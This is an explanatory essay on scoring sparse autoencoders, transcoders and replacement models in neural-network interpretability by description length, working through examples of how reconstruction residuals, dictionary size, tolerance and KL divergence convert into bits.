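# Counting what an interpretation leaves out: error terms and reconstruction loss in two-part codes

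## Dictionaries, residuals and two-part codes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by breaking it into parts that a person can understand. In most methods, they rewrite the network's activations or weights as a combination of simpler parts that comes close to the original but doesn't match it exactly. Anyone comparing two explanations therefore has to decide how much to count what each leaves unexplained.

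One way to count what an interpretation leaves out is to use a two-part code, an idea from information theory. A two-part code is a message that describes first a model and then the model's errors, so that the receiver can rebuild the data. Its length in bits measures both the explanation and its errors on a single scale. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen, whose principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to choose the model that gives the shortest total message.

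### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, at each layer, the model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used in research, the list has 768 entries. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes each layer as adding to this vector twice. First an attention sublayer adds information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which works on one token at a time, adds its output.

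The entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret because a single entry often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. On this view, a feature such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the directions outnumber the entries and overlap.

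A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, and that set is its dictionary. The calculation has two steps:

- The encoder takes the activation vector h and computes z = σ(Uh + b), a list with one coefficient for each direction in the dictionary. Here U and b are learned numbers and σ is a simple function that sets most of the coefficients to zero.
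- The decoder computes ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is one direction, each coefficient in z scales its column, and the sum, plus a constant vector c, approximates h.

The difference e = h − ĥ is the residual: whatever the decomposition fails to reproduce. (Transformer researchers also call the running activation vector the "residual stream", which is an unrelated use of the word.)

SAE training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the usual loss as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest coefficients. Both force most coefficients to zero because a whole body of text spans very many concepts, while any one passage contains few of them. Early SAEs on a one-layer language model learned directions that became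 active on Arabic text or on citations in scientific papers.

A made-up case with three numbers shows the arithmetic. Take the activation vector h = (3, 4, 1) and a dictionary of four directions:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0, 0, 1)
- d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Suppose the encoder measures how far h points along each direction by taking dot products, which gives 3, 4, 1 and 5. TopK with K = 1 keeps only the largest, so z = (0, 0, 0, 5). With c set to zero, the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), and the residual is (0, 0, 1).

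There are two ways to remove that residual. The code could also use d₃, with coefficient 1, which would reproduce h exactly but take two active directions instead of one. Or the dictionary could include a fifth direction along (3, 4, 1), in which case one active direction would be enough but the dictionary would be larger.

Two of these quantities have standard names. L0 is the average number of dictionary elements active per token, which is 1 in the example. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. In the example, the squared error is 1 and the squared length of h is 26, so about 4 percent is missing. The FVU is the same ratio computed over a large sample, with lengths measured from the average activation. Many papers report the variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU.

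### Swapping the approximation into the network

An SAE describes a state of the network, but many questions are about how one state leads to the next. A transcoder is an SAE-like module that predicts a layer's output from its input. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues studied, the encoder takes the input to an MLP sublayer and the decoder approximates the sublayer's output, again as a sum of a few learned directions. The advantage is that the connection between an earlier and a later transcoder feature is then the product of the earlier feature's activation on the current input and a fixed number computed from the weights. With ordinary SAEs on either side of an MLP, both factors change with the input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these per-layer transcoders from cross-layer ones, whose features also contribute to the predicted outputs of all later MLPs.

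Once researchers have trained a transcoder, they can substitute it for the MLP it approximates. A network with some of its parts swapped for a decomposition's approximation is called a replacement model. *Circuit Tracing*, a report by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, uses the term for a language model in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. Dunefsky and colleagues use the same kind of substitution to test a transcoder's fidelity. They measure the original model's next-token prediction loss over a large dataset, replace one MLP with the transcoder, and measure again. The increase in loss shows how much the approximation worsens the model's predictions.

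Errors from several replaced layers can build up, and one remedy is to add them back. The interpretability company Goodfire, in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, distinguishes a full replacement model, which runs on the transcoder's reconstructions alone, from a local one, which corrects each reconstruction by its error on the given prompt. In a circuit graph, a diagram of which parts influence which, this correction appears as an error node, a term that adds back the residual at one place. The graph then matches the original network exactly by construction, as Shi and colleagues point out about the local model in *Circuit Tracing*, where the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The match would be just as exact with a bad transcoder, so it is not evidence that the named parts explain much.

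### Sending a line of points

Suppose someone has measured the water level in a tank once a day for a hundred days, in whole millimetres between 0 and 1,023, and wants to send the readings to a colleague. Each reading takes 10 bits, so sending them all directly takes 1,000 bits. The level rises by about 2.4 millimetres a day, with some noise, so the sender can instead transmit the slope and intercept of a line, followed by each reading's deviation from that line. If the deviations run from −8 to +7, each takes 4 bits.

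The colleague can recover every reading from the line and the deviations. *Extending the Use of MDL for High-Dimensional Problems* (2022) expresses the same split as the code length of the fitted model plus the code length of the residuals given that model. The table shows four choices, at 10 bits per coefficient. The figures are invented, and the figure for the ten-coefficient curve assumes that its extra bends save an average of half a bit a day.

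| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant level | 10 | 800 | 810 |
| A straight line | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| A curve with 10 coefficients | 100 | 350 | 450 |
| A curve with 100 coefficients, through every point | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Going down the table, the model gets longer and the corrections get shorter. The fits have to be compared by their totals, and here the straight line has the shortest. Judging by model length alone would select the constant, while judging by corrections alone would select a curve that merely repeats the data in another form. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* works through the same case with polynomials and explains why the choice matters in practice: a high-degree polynomial that goes through every point of a small sample usually does very badly on a second sample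 from the same source, because it has fitted the noise.

A description length is always relative to a stated code, so these totals depend on conventions. The choice of ten bits per coefficient favours the last row, since a curve with a hundred coefficients would need far finer numbers to pass through every point. Coarser coefficients shorten the model but worsen the fit. This matters a good deal for models as large as neural networks, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the precision used to round the parameters affects the trade-off. According to Grünwald, a model that assigns probabilities to data gives one reasonable code for the data, but there are many reasonable codes for the model itself. The same hypothesis can be long in one and short in another, which puts the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

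### Two published numbers and three costs

Interpretability papers mostly report sparsity and reconstruction quality as two separate numbers, often as the axes of a plot, without adding them into a total. Dunefsky and colleagues trained several SAEs and transcoders on the same inputs with different penalty strengths, and scored each by its L0 and its effect on the model's loss. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does the same outside language, plotting variance explained against L0 for vectors that describe pixels of the Earth's surface.

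Sparsity and reconstruction error are sometimes enough to rank two methods. In the Earth study, SAEs with learned directions left 2.7 percent of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 16, against 22 percent for a baseline with a frozen decoder, and they had lower error at every L0 the study compared. They therefore rank higher however sparsity is weighed against error. The ranking is less clear when one method is sparser and the other more accurate. Suppose one SAE uses 40 directions per token and misses 20 percent of the variance, while another uses 80 and misses 10 percent. A reader can't tell from these scores alone whether the smaller error justifies the 40 extra directions.

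The same kind of trade occurs in training. Shi and colleagues explain that the penalty on coefficient size falls as coefficients shrink, even when the same directions stay active, so an SAE can lower its penalty by accepting more reconstruction error.

SAEBench, a benchmark that covers more than 200 dictionaries, has eight metrics. Shi and colleagues report that its makers chose not to combine them because any weighting would hide the trade-offs. That is a sound objection to weights picked for convenience. A two-part code partly answers it by measuring both directions and corrections in bits, which can be added without choosing weights, but it doesn't measure whether a person can understand the directions. The code must also include everything the receiver needs.

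For a dictionary method the receiver needs three things, and each has a cost:

1. The dictionary: the directions themselves, which the sender states once.
2. The use of the dictionary on each input: which directions are active on this token, and how strongly.
3. The residual: the corrections that turn the approximation back into the original.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, wrote this sum for image patches well before anyone applied SAEs to language models. In the symbols used above, the total is L(D) + L(z | D) + L(e | z, D), where L is length in bits and the bar means "given". They rounded D, z and e to finite precision, since an unrounded real number would take infinitely many bits.

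Their code for which dictionary directions are active shows what L0 leaves out. It sends the number of active directions and then which combination it is, using log₂ p + log₂ C(p, k) bits, where p is the size of the dictionary, k is the number active and C(p, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of p. This takes about 500 bits per token for 50 active directions out of 16,384 and about 550 for 50 out of 32,768, not counting the coefficients, although L0 is 50 in both cases. In the Earth study, going from 512 directions to 2,048 at an L0 of 16 changed the variance explained by less than 0.01, so the two SAEs nearly coincide on a plot of variance against L0. But in a message, the larger one needs about 32 more bits per pixel to identify its 16 active directions, and its dictionary is four times as long.

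The number of bits per token needed to describe the dictionary depends on how much data the dictionary is used for. Ramírez and Sapiro round its entries more finely as the number of samples n grows, which adds roughly ½ log₂ n bits for each entry. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions with 768 numbers each, that is about 125 million bits when n is a million tokens, or 125 bits per token. With a billion tokens, it falls to about a fifth of a bit per token. Leaving the dictionary out of the total is therefore a serious omission at a million tokens but harmless at a billion.

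The two published numbers, L0 and the FVU, can both be as good as possible when the dictionary is only a copy of the data, because neither counts the dictionary's size. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) consider a dictionary with one entry for every activation in the dataset. Each vector then needs a single active direction and has no residual, so L0 is 1 and the FVU is 0.

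Leaving the residual out of the description length produces the opposite absurdity. The shortest description of h = (3, 4, 1) is then an empty dictionary with nothing active, and the residual is the whole vector. Researchers who do not count the residual therefore need another way to keep it small. Ayonrinde and colleagues set a tolerance, a size of error they agree to ignore, and look for the shortest description among SAEs that stay within it. Errors within the tolerance add nothing to the description length, even if one SAE leaves twice as much unexplained as another.

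## Turning a residual into bits

To charge for a residual instead of only limiting its size, a researcher needs a rule that converts errors into bits. One such rule prices errors in the activations, and another prices errors in the network's outputs. Either can fill the last term of the full cost, which for N tokens of data is

L(total) = L(D) + Σᵢ [ L(zᵢ | D) + L(eᵢ | zᵢ, D) ].

This is the earlier three-part sum, with the bits for the codes z and the residual e added up over the tokens. Dividing by N gives the total bits per token, which is L(D)/N plus the average number of bits for the codes and the average number for the residual.

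Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) apply this account to DINOv3, a vision model, in *Structuring Sparsity*. They count the choice of active elements separately from the coefficients, so their version has four terms. Their dictionary elements are blocks of several directions that become active together. If each block has only one direction, the result is an ordinary SAE.

How fast L(D)/N shrinks depends on how precisely the sender encodes the dictionary. At a fixed precision, L(D) is constant, as Ayonrinde and colleagues assume, and ten times as much data cuts each token's share to a tenth. Fel and colleagues use about ½ log₂ N bits for each free number in the dictionary, as Ramírez and Sapiro did, so the share falls a little more slowly. The codes and the residual don't shrink this way, because the sender transmits a new code and residual for every token.

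### Errors in the activations

Take one entry of the residual, and suppose that its values across many tokens follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance s². The receiver accepts a mean squared error of δ, the tolerance. The smallest average number of bits that achieves this is

½ log₂(s²/δ) if s² is larger than δ, and 0 otherwise.

The formula comes from rate–distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of compression with a permitted error. A rough argument explains its form. The values spread over a range proportional to the standard deviation s, which contains about s/√δ cells of width √δ. A correction accurate to about √δ only has to identify one of these cells. That takes log₂(s/√δ) bits, which equals ½ log₂(s²/δ). With a residual variance of 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.01, the correction takes one bit.

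Each extra bit halves the typical error, which divides the squared error by four. *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling*, an online teaching page, calls this the "6 dB per bit" rule. Real codes do slightly worse than the formula and approach it only by coding many numbers together.

Without a dictionary, the sender would have to code the activations themselves. If each entry has variance σ², that costs ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits per dimension. A dictionary leaves a residual of variance FVU × σ², which costs ½ log₂(FVU × σ²/δ). The difference is what the dictionary saves on each dimension:

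½ log₂(1/FVU).

The tolerance cancels as long as the residual variance exceeds it. An FVU of 25 percent saves one bit per dimension, 10 percent saves 1.66 bits and 1 percent saves 3.32. Each halving of the FVU saves another half a bit per dimension.

This makes it possible to compare the two SAEs from the previous section, one with 40 active directions per token and an FVU of 20 percent, the other with 80 and 10 percent. Suppose that the activations have 768 entries, both dictionaries have 16,384 directions, and each coefficient takes 8 bits. In bits per token, leaving out the dictionary, the comparison is:

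| | 40 directions, FVU 20% | 80 directions, FVU 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the active directions | 415 | 739 |
| Coefficients | 320 | 640 |
| Total for the codes | 735 | 1,379 |
| Saved by coding the residual instead of the activation | 892 | 1,276 |
| Net saving | 157 | −103 |

The sparser SAE takes 260 fewer bits per token than the denser one. The denser SAE is worse than having no dictionary, since sending the activations directly would take 103 fewer bits. It therefore fails what Ramírez and Sapiro call the "basic MDL sanity check", that a code should be shorter than a raw description of the data.

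The ranking depends on the assumptions, however. The denser SAE would have the lower total if each coefficient took less than about 1.5 bits. It would also have the lower total if the activations had 4,096 entries, because halving the FVU would then save 2,048 bits instead of 384, for the same 644 extra bits of code.

### Stating the tolerance

The code length of a residual is defined only for a stated tolerance δ. Dividing δ by four adds one bit per dimension, or 768 bits per token in this example, and the code length grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Published totals are therefore comparable only if they use the same tolerance.

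Differences between totals are less sensitive to the tolerance, but they also change once it is close to the size of the residuals. The next table gives the number of bits per dimension for the activations and for two SAEs, with δ as a share of the activation variance.

| Tolerance | Activations sent directly | Residual at FVU 10% | Residual at FVU 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.32 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
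| 8% | 1.82 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.16 | 0 | 0 |

At a tolerance of 1 percent, the more accurate SAE saves half a bit per dimension over the other. At 20 percent it saves nothing, so any extra bits in its codes are wasted.

Digital images have a natural tolerance, the step between pixel values. Ramírez and Sapiro round the error to the same steps, so the receiver recovers an 8-bit image exactly. Fel and colleagues looked for a tolerance for activations by testing how much rounding affects the tasks they are used for. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely, passed them to a fixed linear classifier or predictor, and checked when performance dropped. Image classification and segmentation (labelling the regions of an image) hardly suffered until about 20 percent of the variance was gone. Depth estimation could lose only about 10 percent before its accuracy fell below 95 percent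 of the original.

So the tolerance depends on the task. A limit found by rounding also may not carry over to SAEs, because rounding spreads small errors over all directions, while an SAE may lose the same amount of variance in the few directions that a task depends on.

### Residuals with unequal variances

The calculations so far assume every dimension has the same variance. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and their entries are correlated. The usual remedy is to rotate the axes until the components are uncorrelated, then divide the permitted error among them using reverse water-filling.

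*Regularized Residual Quantization* (2017) gives the rule for allocating bits among independent Gaussian components. The sender chooses a level γ and gives each component with variance above γ enough bits to reduce its error to γ. The other components get no bits, so their errors equal their variances. The sender sets γ so that the errors add up to the permitted total.

If a residual has four components with variances 64, 16, 1 and 1, and the total permitted error is 10, the sender can ignore the two small components. Each then adds an error of 1, less than the 2.5 that an equal split would allow. That leaves 8 for the two large components, so γ is 4. The first costs ½ log₂(64/4) = 2 bits and the second costs ½ log₂(16/4) = 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits. Someone who knew only that the variances add up to 82, and assumed four equal components, would get 6.1 bits.

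The FVU alone therefore doesn't determine how many bits the residual takes. If two SAEs both miss 10 percent of the variance, the one whose errors lie in fewer directions needs fewer bits for its residual. The saving of ½ log₂(1/FVU) bits per dimension is exact when the dictionary shrinks the variance by the same factor in every direction and all the residual variances stay above the tolerance.

Fel and colleagues count the bits in their residuals this way, using the variances of the uncorrelated components measured on held-out activations. They use δ directly as the water level, but soften the cut-off by assigning ½ log₂(1 + λ/δ) bits to a component of variance λ. The two formulas agree when λ is much larger than δ. When λ equals δ, the softened formula gives half a bit and the original gives zero. At a tolerance of 20 percent, an SAE that explains more than 80 percent of the variance has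 an average λ below δ, so much of its residual bit count can come from the softening.

In Fel and colleagues' results, larger blocks leave a smaller residual but need more coefficients. When the directions in a block were kept perpendicular, the total code was shortest at two to four directions per block. Reconstruction quality improved with every increase in block size, dictionary size or number of active blocks, so it couldn't have settled the block size on its own. The minima were shallow, and the researchers rely on the direction of the effect rather than on a particular block size.

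### Why the Gaussian price is a ceiling

For a given variance and tolerance, no distribution needs more bits than the Gaussian. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (2012) shows that a code designed for Gaussian data also works, at the same tolerance, for any source of smaller variance that meets a mild statistical condition. A researcher who uses the Gaussian bit count for a residual may therefore overestimate the bits it needs, but won't underestimate them.

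The codes in that work are sparse sums of columns from a random dictionary. At rates above 1.15 bits per number, they describe pure Gaussian noise as efficiently as any code can, even though the noise contains no features to find. A sparse description of activations is therefore evidence of structure only if it is shorter than a Gaussian code for the same activations.

A residual can take fewer bits to encode than a Gaussian one because of the shape of its distribution. Ramírez and Sapiro point out that the error of a sparse model includes systematic error, from places where the model is wrong, as well as measurement noise. They represent the systematic part with a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. At a fine tolerance, a purely Laplacian residual takes about 0.1 fewer bits per dimension than a Gaussian one of the same variance.

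Predicting part of the residual can save many more bits. The receiver already has the codes for the current token and everything sent for earlier tokens. If a formula can predict part of the residual from these, the sender only has to transmit the rest. A formula that predicts half of the residual's variance saves half a bit per dimension, or 384 bits per token for activations with 768 entries. The sender also has to transmit the formula, so its length counts toward the total, as the dictionary's does. A large saving means that the residual contains regularities that the dictionary doesn't capture.

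### Errors in the outputs

Researchers often care less about exact activations than about what the network predicts. They can then compare the original model's next-token distribution, P, with the replacement model's, Q.

A code built for Q uses −log₂ Q(x) bits for token x, so likely tokens get short codewords. Grünwald describes this as the only reasonable code for data when a hypothesis assigns probabilities to them. Suppose that the original network generates a token by sampling from P, and the receiver has only the replacement model. The sender must then use the code built for Q, and the average length is Σ P(x) × (−log₂ Q(x)). If the receiver had the original network, the average would be Σ P(x) × (−log₂ P(x)). The excess is the KL divergence:

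KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here is a case with a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | P | Q | Bits with the code for P | Bits with the code for Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.515 | 1.000 | +0.485 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.322 | 1.737 | −0.585 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.322 | 2.322 | −1.000 |
| Average, weighted by P | | | 1.157 | 1.280 | +0.123 |

Tokens B and C take fewer bits with the code for Q, but the original network produces them too rarely to make up for the extra bits spent on A. The replacement model therefore adds about 0.123 bits per token on average. Sending long runs of tokens together makes fractions of a bit possible. Many papers use natural logarithms and report KL in nats. In those units, the figure is about 0.085 nats per token.

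KL is never negative, because no code is shorter on average than the one built for the distribution that produces the data. It also depends on the order of P and Q. Exchanging them gives 0.133 bits, which is the excess code length when the replacement model generates the tokens and the receiver has the original. P has to be the original network when KL is used to measure a replacement model's errors.

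Ramírez and Sapiro define a related overhead, called redundancy, for a single piece of data. It compares a code with the best model in a family, chosen after seeing the data. KL instead averages over all the data that one fixed model, here the original network, would produce.

KL measures the average extra bits needed to encode a sampled token, not the bits needed to send the full list of output probabilities. A receiver who has Q and learns that the token was A still doesn't know that the original gave A a probability of 0.7. Sending P itself would take 16 bits in this example at 8 bits per number, since the third probability follows from the other two. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it would take about 400,000 bits per position. A small KL therefore doesn't mean that a replacement model closely reproduces the original's probabilities.

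Unlikely tokens in particular have almost no effect on the KL. If the original gives a token a probability of one in a million and the replacement gives it one in a billion, the disagreement adds only about 0.00001 bits, so anyone studying rare outputs has to measure them separately.

### The rise in loss on ordinary text

Interpretability papers often report the rise in cross-entropy loss instead, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ Q(x) over tokens from a dataset, which people usually wrote. If T is the distribution of the next token in that text, the rise in loss is

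Σ T(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

This has the same logarithms as the KL, but weights them by how often each token occurs in the text. The two are equal when the original network predicts the text perfectly, so that T equals P. Otherwise they can differ widely. With the P and Q above, if A, B and C occur in the text with probabilities 0.59, 0.30 and 0.11, the loss rises by only about 0.001 bits, although the KL is still 0.123 bits. If the text's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the replacement model predicts it perfectly and the loss falls by 0.133 bits.

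Averaging the loss over a dataset hides more disagreement, because the replacement may do worse than the original in one context and better in another, and the two changes cancel. KL divergence can't cancel this way, because it is zero or positive in every context.

The change in loss is the correct measure for compressing text, and a negative value means that the replacement model compresses better than the original network. But if the goal is to explain the original network, a negative value comes from predictions that differ from the network's, which KL divergence counts as errors.

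### When a larger dictionary pays for itself

A larger dictionary takes more bits to state but may reduce the residual on every token, so whether it shortens the total code depends on the number of tokens. Suppose a larger dictionary adds 10 million bits to L(D) and cuts the KL by 0.02 bits per token, with everything else equal. The savings equal the added bits at 10,000,000 / 0.02 = 500 million tokens. At 100 million tokens, the larger dictionary saves only 2 million bits, so the total code is 8 million bits longer. At a billion tokens, it saves 20 million bits, and the total code is 10 million bits shorter.

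At ½ log₂ N bits per number, with N equal to 500 million, 10 million bits can encode about 900 extra directions of 768 numbers each. That is a modest addition to a dictionary of 16,384 directions, yet it still takes hundreds of millions of tokens for the extra directions to save as many bits as they take to encode.

This calculation assumes "everything else equal", which fails if the sender transmits the codes. Identifying the active directions then takes more bits with a larger dictionary, about 50 more per token in the first section's example, which far exceeds the 0.02 bits saved. The calculation suits a receiver who has the input text and can run the replacement model to work out the codes, so it depends on what we assume the receiver knows.

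If we count the bits needed to encode the activation error, a larger dictionary can make up for its added length much sooner. Suppose adding the same 10 million bits to the dictionary halved the FVU of activations with 768 entries, and the codes took no more bits than before. Each token would then take 384 fewer bits, and the total saving would match the added 10 million bits after about 26,000 tokens.

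### One target, one price

The total should include either the bits for correcting activations or the KL at the output, not both. If the sender corrects an activation exactly and the receiver can run the later layers of the original network, the receiver gets the original's probabilities and the KL is zero. Adding the KL that the activation errors would have caused to the bits for correcting them counts the same errors twice.

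If the outputs are the target, the sender can skip the activation correction and instead use the extra bits given by the KL to encode the outputs. The two bit counts can differ greatly for the same residual. In the first section's example, the dictionary returned (3, 4, 0) for the activation (3, 4, 1). If the later layers don't use the third entry, the missing 1 adds no bits to the code for the outputs, but a receiver who wants the activation still needs bits to recover it.

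*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) separates the two targets in the same way. It poses one rate–distortion problem for a network layer, where distortion is the drop in task performance, and another for an SAE, where distortion is the squared error in the activations. Low distortion in one doesn't guarantee low distortion in the other.

A single count of bits can still include both kinds of correction. The sender might roughly correct the activations and then correct the tokens that the network predicts from them. The KL must then be computed with the roughly corrected activations, because the bits already counted for that correction remove part of the error.

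### Charging for errors or setting a limit

Many accounts limit the error instead of counting the bits needed to encode it. Ayonrinde and colleagues do this with their tolerance, which can apply to either the reconstruction error or the network's cross-entropy with the SAE swapped in. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, look for the lowest L0 among SAEs whose squared error is within a budget. They treat the SAE's parameters as "shared infrastructure" that the sender and receiver already have, so the dictionary adds nothing to the code length, and neither does the residual.

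If we set a limit on FVU, the ranking depends on the limit we choose. Of the two SAEs compared earlier, one has 40 active directions and an FVU of 20 percent, and the other has 80 and 10 percent. With a limit of 25 percent, both qualify and the sparser one wins. With a limit of 15 percent, only the denser one qualifies, so it wins even though its codes take 644 more bits per token. If we instead count the residual's bits with a Gaussian code, the sparser one wins by 260 bits at any tolerance below both residuals.

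In a toy model from Mencattini and colleagues, each activation is a sum of concepts, and each concept is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to all the others. They prove that if each of an SAE's directions matches a single concept, L0 plus the mean squared error always equals the average number of concepts present. Using one more direction per token therefore always removes one unit of squared error. Such SAEs can split this total between L0 and error in any way, and the limit on error determines which one comes out best. Measuring both in bits would instead compare the number of bits needed to send one more active direction with the number needed to correct the error it removes.

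The basic logic of MDL gives a reason to count the bits needed to encode the residual. *The Long and the Short of It* (2019), which applies two-part codes to sequences of events, states that compression has to be lossless for a fair comparison between models. Two SAEs that both meet an error limit may give the receiver approximations of different quality, so comparing their description lengths compares messages with different contents. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their GPT-2 example, where they call comparing a lossy SAE with lossless codes slightly unfair. Requiring all the candidates to have the same error reduces the problem, although residuals of equal size can still take different numbers of bits to encode.

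Limiting the residual has practical advantages over counting it in bits. It doesn't require a code for the residual, so it avoids assumptions about Gaussian errors and unequal variances. It also suits applications with a minimum standard, such as depth estimation, which became unreliable when DINOv3's activations lost more than 10 percent of their variance. And it avoids treating a bit of residual as equal to a bit of dictionary or code, even though a person can study the named directions and can't learn much from a long list of corrections.

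Fel and colleagues combine the two approaches by basing δ on the accuracy a task needs and adding bits for errors above it. With a small δ, almost every error adds to the total. If δ is larger than every residual variance, the residual adds no bits under the original cut-off formula, and the shortest description is the one whose dictionary and codes take the fewest bits together.

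## What is being described, and to whom

The calculations so far describe activations to a receiver who lacks them. The choice of what to describe and the assumption about what the receiver already has are both open to dispute. A researcher could instead describe the network's weights, or everything the network does on a dataset, and could assume that the receiver has most of the network or none of it.

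### The network, or the network and its data

In 2024 Lee Sharkey, who also worked with Ayonrinde and colleagues on description lengths for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), published a research agenda with SAEs as its main tool. He wanted short, accurate descriptions of networks. A network's weights describe it perfectly accurately, but that description is very long. He argued that SAEs shorten the description because the sparsity penalty leaves fewer features active on each input.

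Erik Jenner, another AI safety researcher, doubted that SAEs give shorter descriptions in any meaningful sense, because fewer features are active but there are more features in total and the loss is higher. He thought it would be hard to describe a network in much less space than its parameters take up. He wasn't persuaded by counting only the active features, since a large enough dictionary could have just one feature active at a time. He added that anyone willing to accept a much higher loss could train a smaller model instead.

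A transcoder can be a longer description of an MLP sublayer than the sublayer's own weights. In GPT-2 small, each MLP sublayer has 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden units and 768 outputs, so it has about 4.7 million weights. A transcoder with 16,384 features needs about 25 million numbers for its encoder and decoder, more than five times as many, and it still makes errors.

Sharkey answered that the object to describe is the network together with a dataset. A network with features in superposition can do different computations on different inputs, so the weights alone don't show what it does on a given input. The combined object is much larger than the network, so a description of it can be longer than the network and still be a compression. With one feature per data point, the description would grow in proportion to the dataset, but it grows more slowly if new inputs are mostly new combinations of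 parts already described. He gave the same answer about smaller models. One that performed equally well would presumably do more of its computation in superposition, so a description of its behaviour on the data would be about as long.

On this view the transcoder looks better. With 50 features active on a token, its output depends on about 77,000 of its parameters, while the original sublayer uses all 4.7 million weights. The 77,000 figure leaves out the work of finding the 50 features, which takes the whole encoder.

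The size of the combined object depends on what it includes. Another participant pointed out that language models typically train on perhaps 20 tokens per parameter, so the dataset is larger than the network only by a constant factor. Sharkey thought that the two sizes multiply, since every token interacts with the weights to produce activations. For a network with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, that gives 2 × 10¹⁷ interactions. But a receiver with the weights and the text can compute all of them, so they need to be listed only for someone who can't run the network, or who wouldn't understand it any better after running it.

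Jenner asked for a formal definition and proposed three. The first was the length of the shortest program that approximately outputs the network and dataset, but he thought SAEs would be far longer. The second counted the parameters in a fixed graph of linear maps, which didn't seem to involve the dataset. The third counted the connections in an arithmetic circuit that approximates the network on the data. He considered this the most promising for SAEs, but it wasn't clear to him that they would do better than even the original network.

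Sharkey admitted that he had no good formal definition, and he replaced the word "explanation" with "description", because an explanation must also include what the parts mean. He agreed that an SAE is a longer description of the network alone than the neurons are. Jenner accepted that he had misread the claim that an SAE describes the network, while a list of the features each input activates describes the network on its data. He still thought that the argument depended on three undefined words, "parts", "active" and "compress", and that defining them was a conceptual problem rather than a matter of spelling out a clear intuition.

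Someone else in the discussion suggested defining an explanation as a formal proof. Anyone can count the length of a proof about a network's behaviour on a dataset, and work on compact proofs has since applied the idea to small models. This definition makes "compress" precise, but it doesn't guarantee that the steps of the proof correspond to parts a person would recognise.

A two-part code also requires choosing what "part", "active" and "compression" mean. For an SAE, the parts are directions, a part is active if its coefficient isn't zero, and compression means a shorter message in the stated code. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a different choice, in which the parts are pieces of the weights and a part is active if it matters causally on a given input. It describes this as a proxy, since the eventual aim is a short description of the computation, and a computation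 can be complicated even if it uses few parameters.

### What the receiver already has

A message needs to contain only what the receiver lacks. The next table shows how much this matters for the SAE with 40 active directions and an FVU of 20 percent, used on a million tokens with a tolerance of 1 percent of the variance. The layers after the dictionary are assumed to have 50 million parameters of 8 bits each.

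| The receiver already has | The sender transmits | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The text and the original network | Nothing | 0 |
| The later layers and the dictionary | Codes (735) and residual (1,660) | 2,395 |
| The later layers | The same, plus the dictionary (125) | 2,520 |
| None of these | The same, plus the later layers (400) | 2,920 |

A receiver who has the text and the network can compute every activation and output exactly. The sender needs no extra bits to convey the behaviour, there is no residual to correct, and any dictionary only makes the message longer. Compression therefore can't be the reason to give this receiver an SAE. Most interpretability researchers, who have the weights and still don't understand the network, are in this position.

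If the receiver has only the later layers, sending the activations directly takes 2,551 bits per token. The SAE saves 31 bits per token, or 156 if the receiver also has the dictionary. Most of the apparent saving can therefore come from assuming that the receiver already has the dictionary, at least for a dataset of this size.

Treating the later layers as known affects comparisons between SAEs and other kinds of description, but not the ranking of two dictionaries at the same layer, since both would need the same 400 bits. The smaller model that Jenner proposed would turn text directly into outputs, so it wouldn't need those layers, and leaving them out of the total favours the SAE. It also favours SAEs at early layers over SAEs at late ones, because more of the network is left out of the total.

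A sender can leave even a trained network's weights out of the message if the receiver can reproduce the training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of an untrained model and agree on the training procedure. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the correct labels. She sends each label using a code based on the current model's predictions. Bob can train on the labels as he receives them, so he ends up with the same trained model as Alice.

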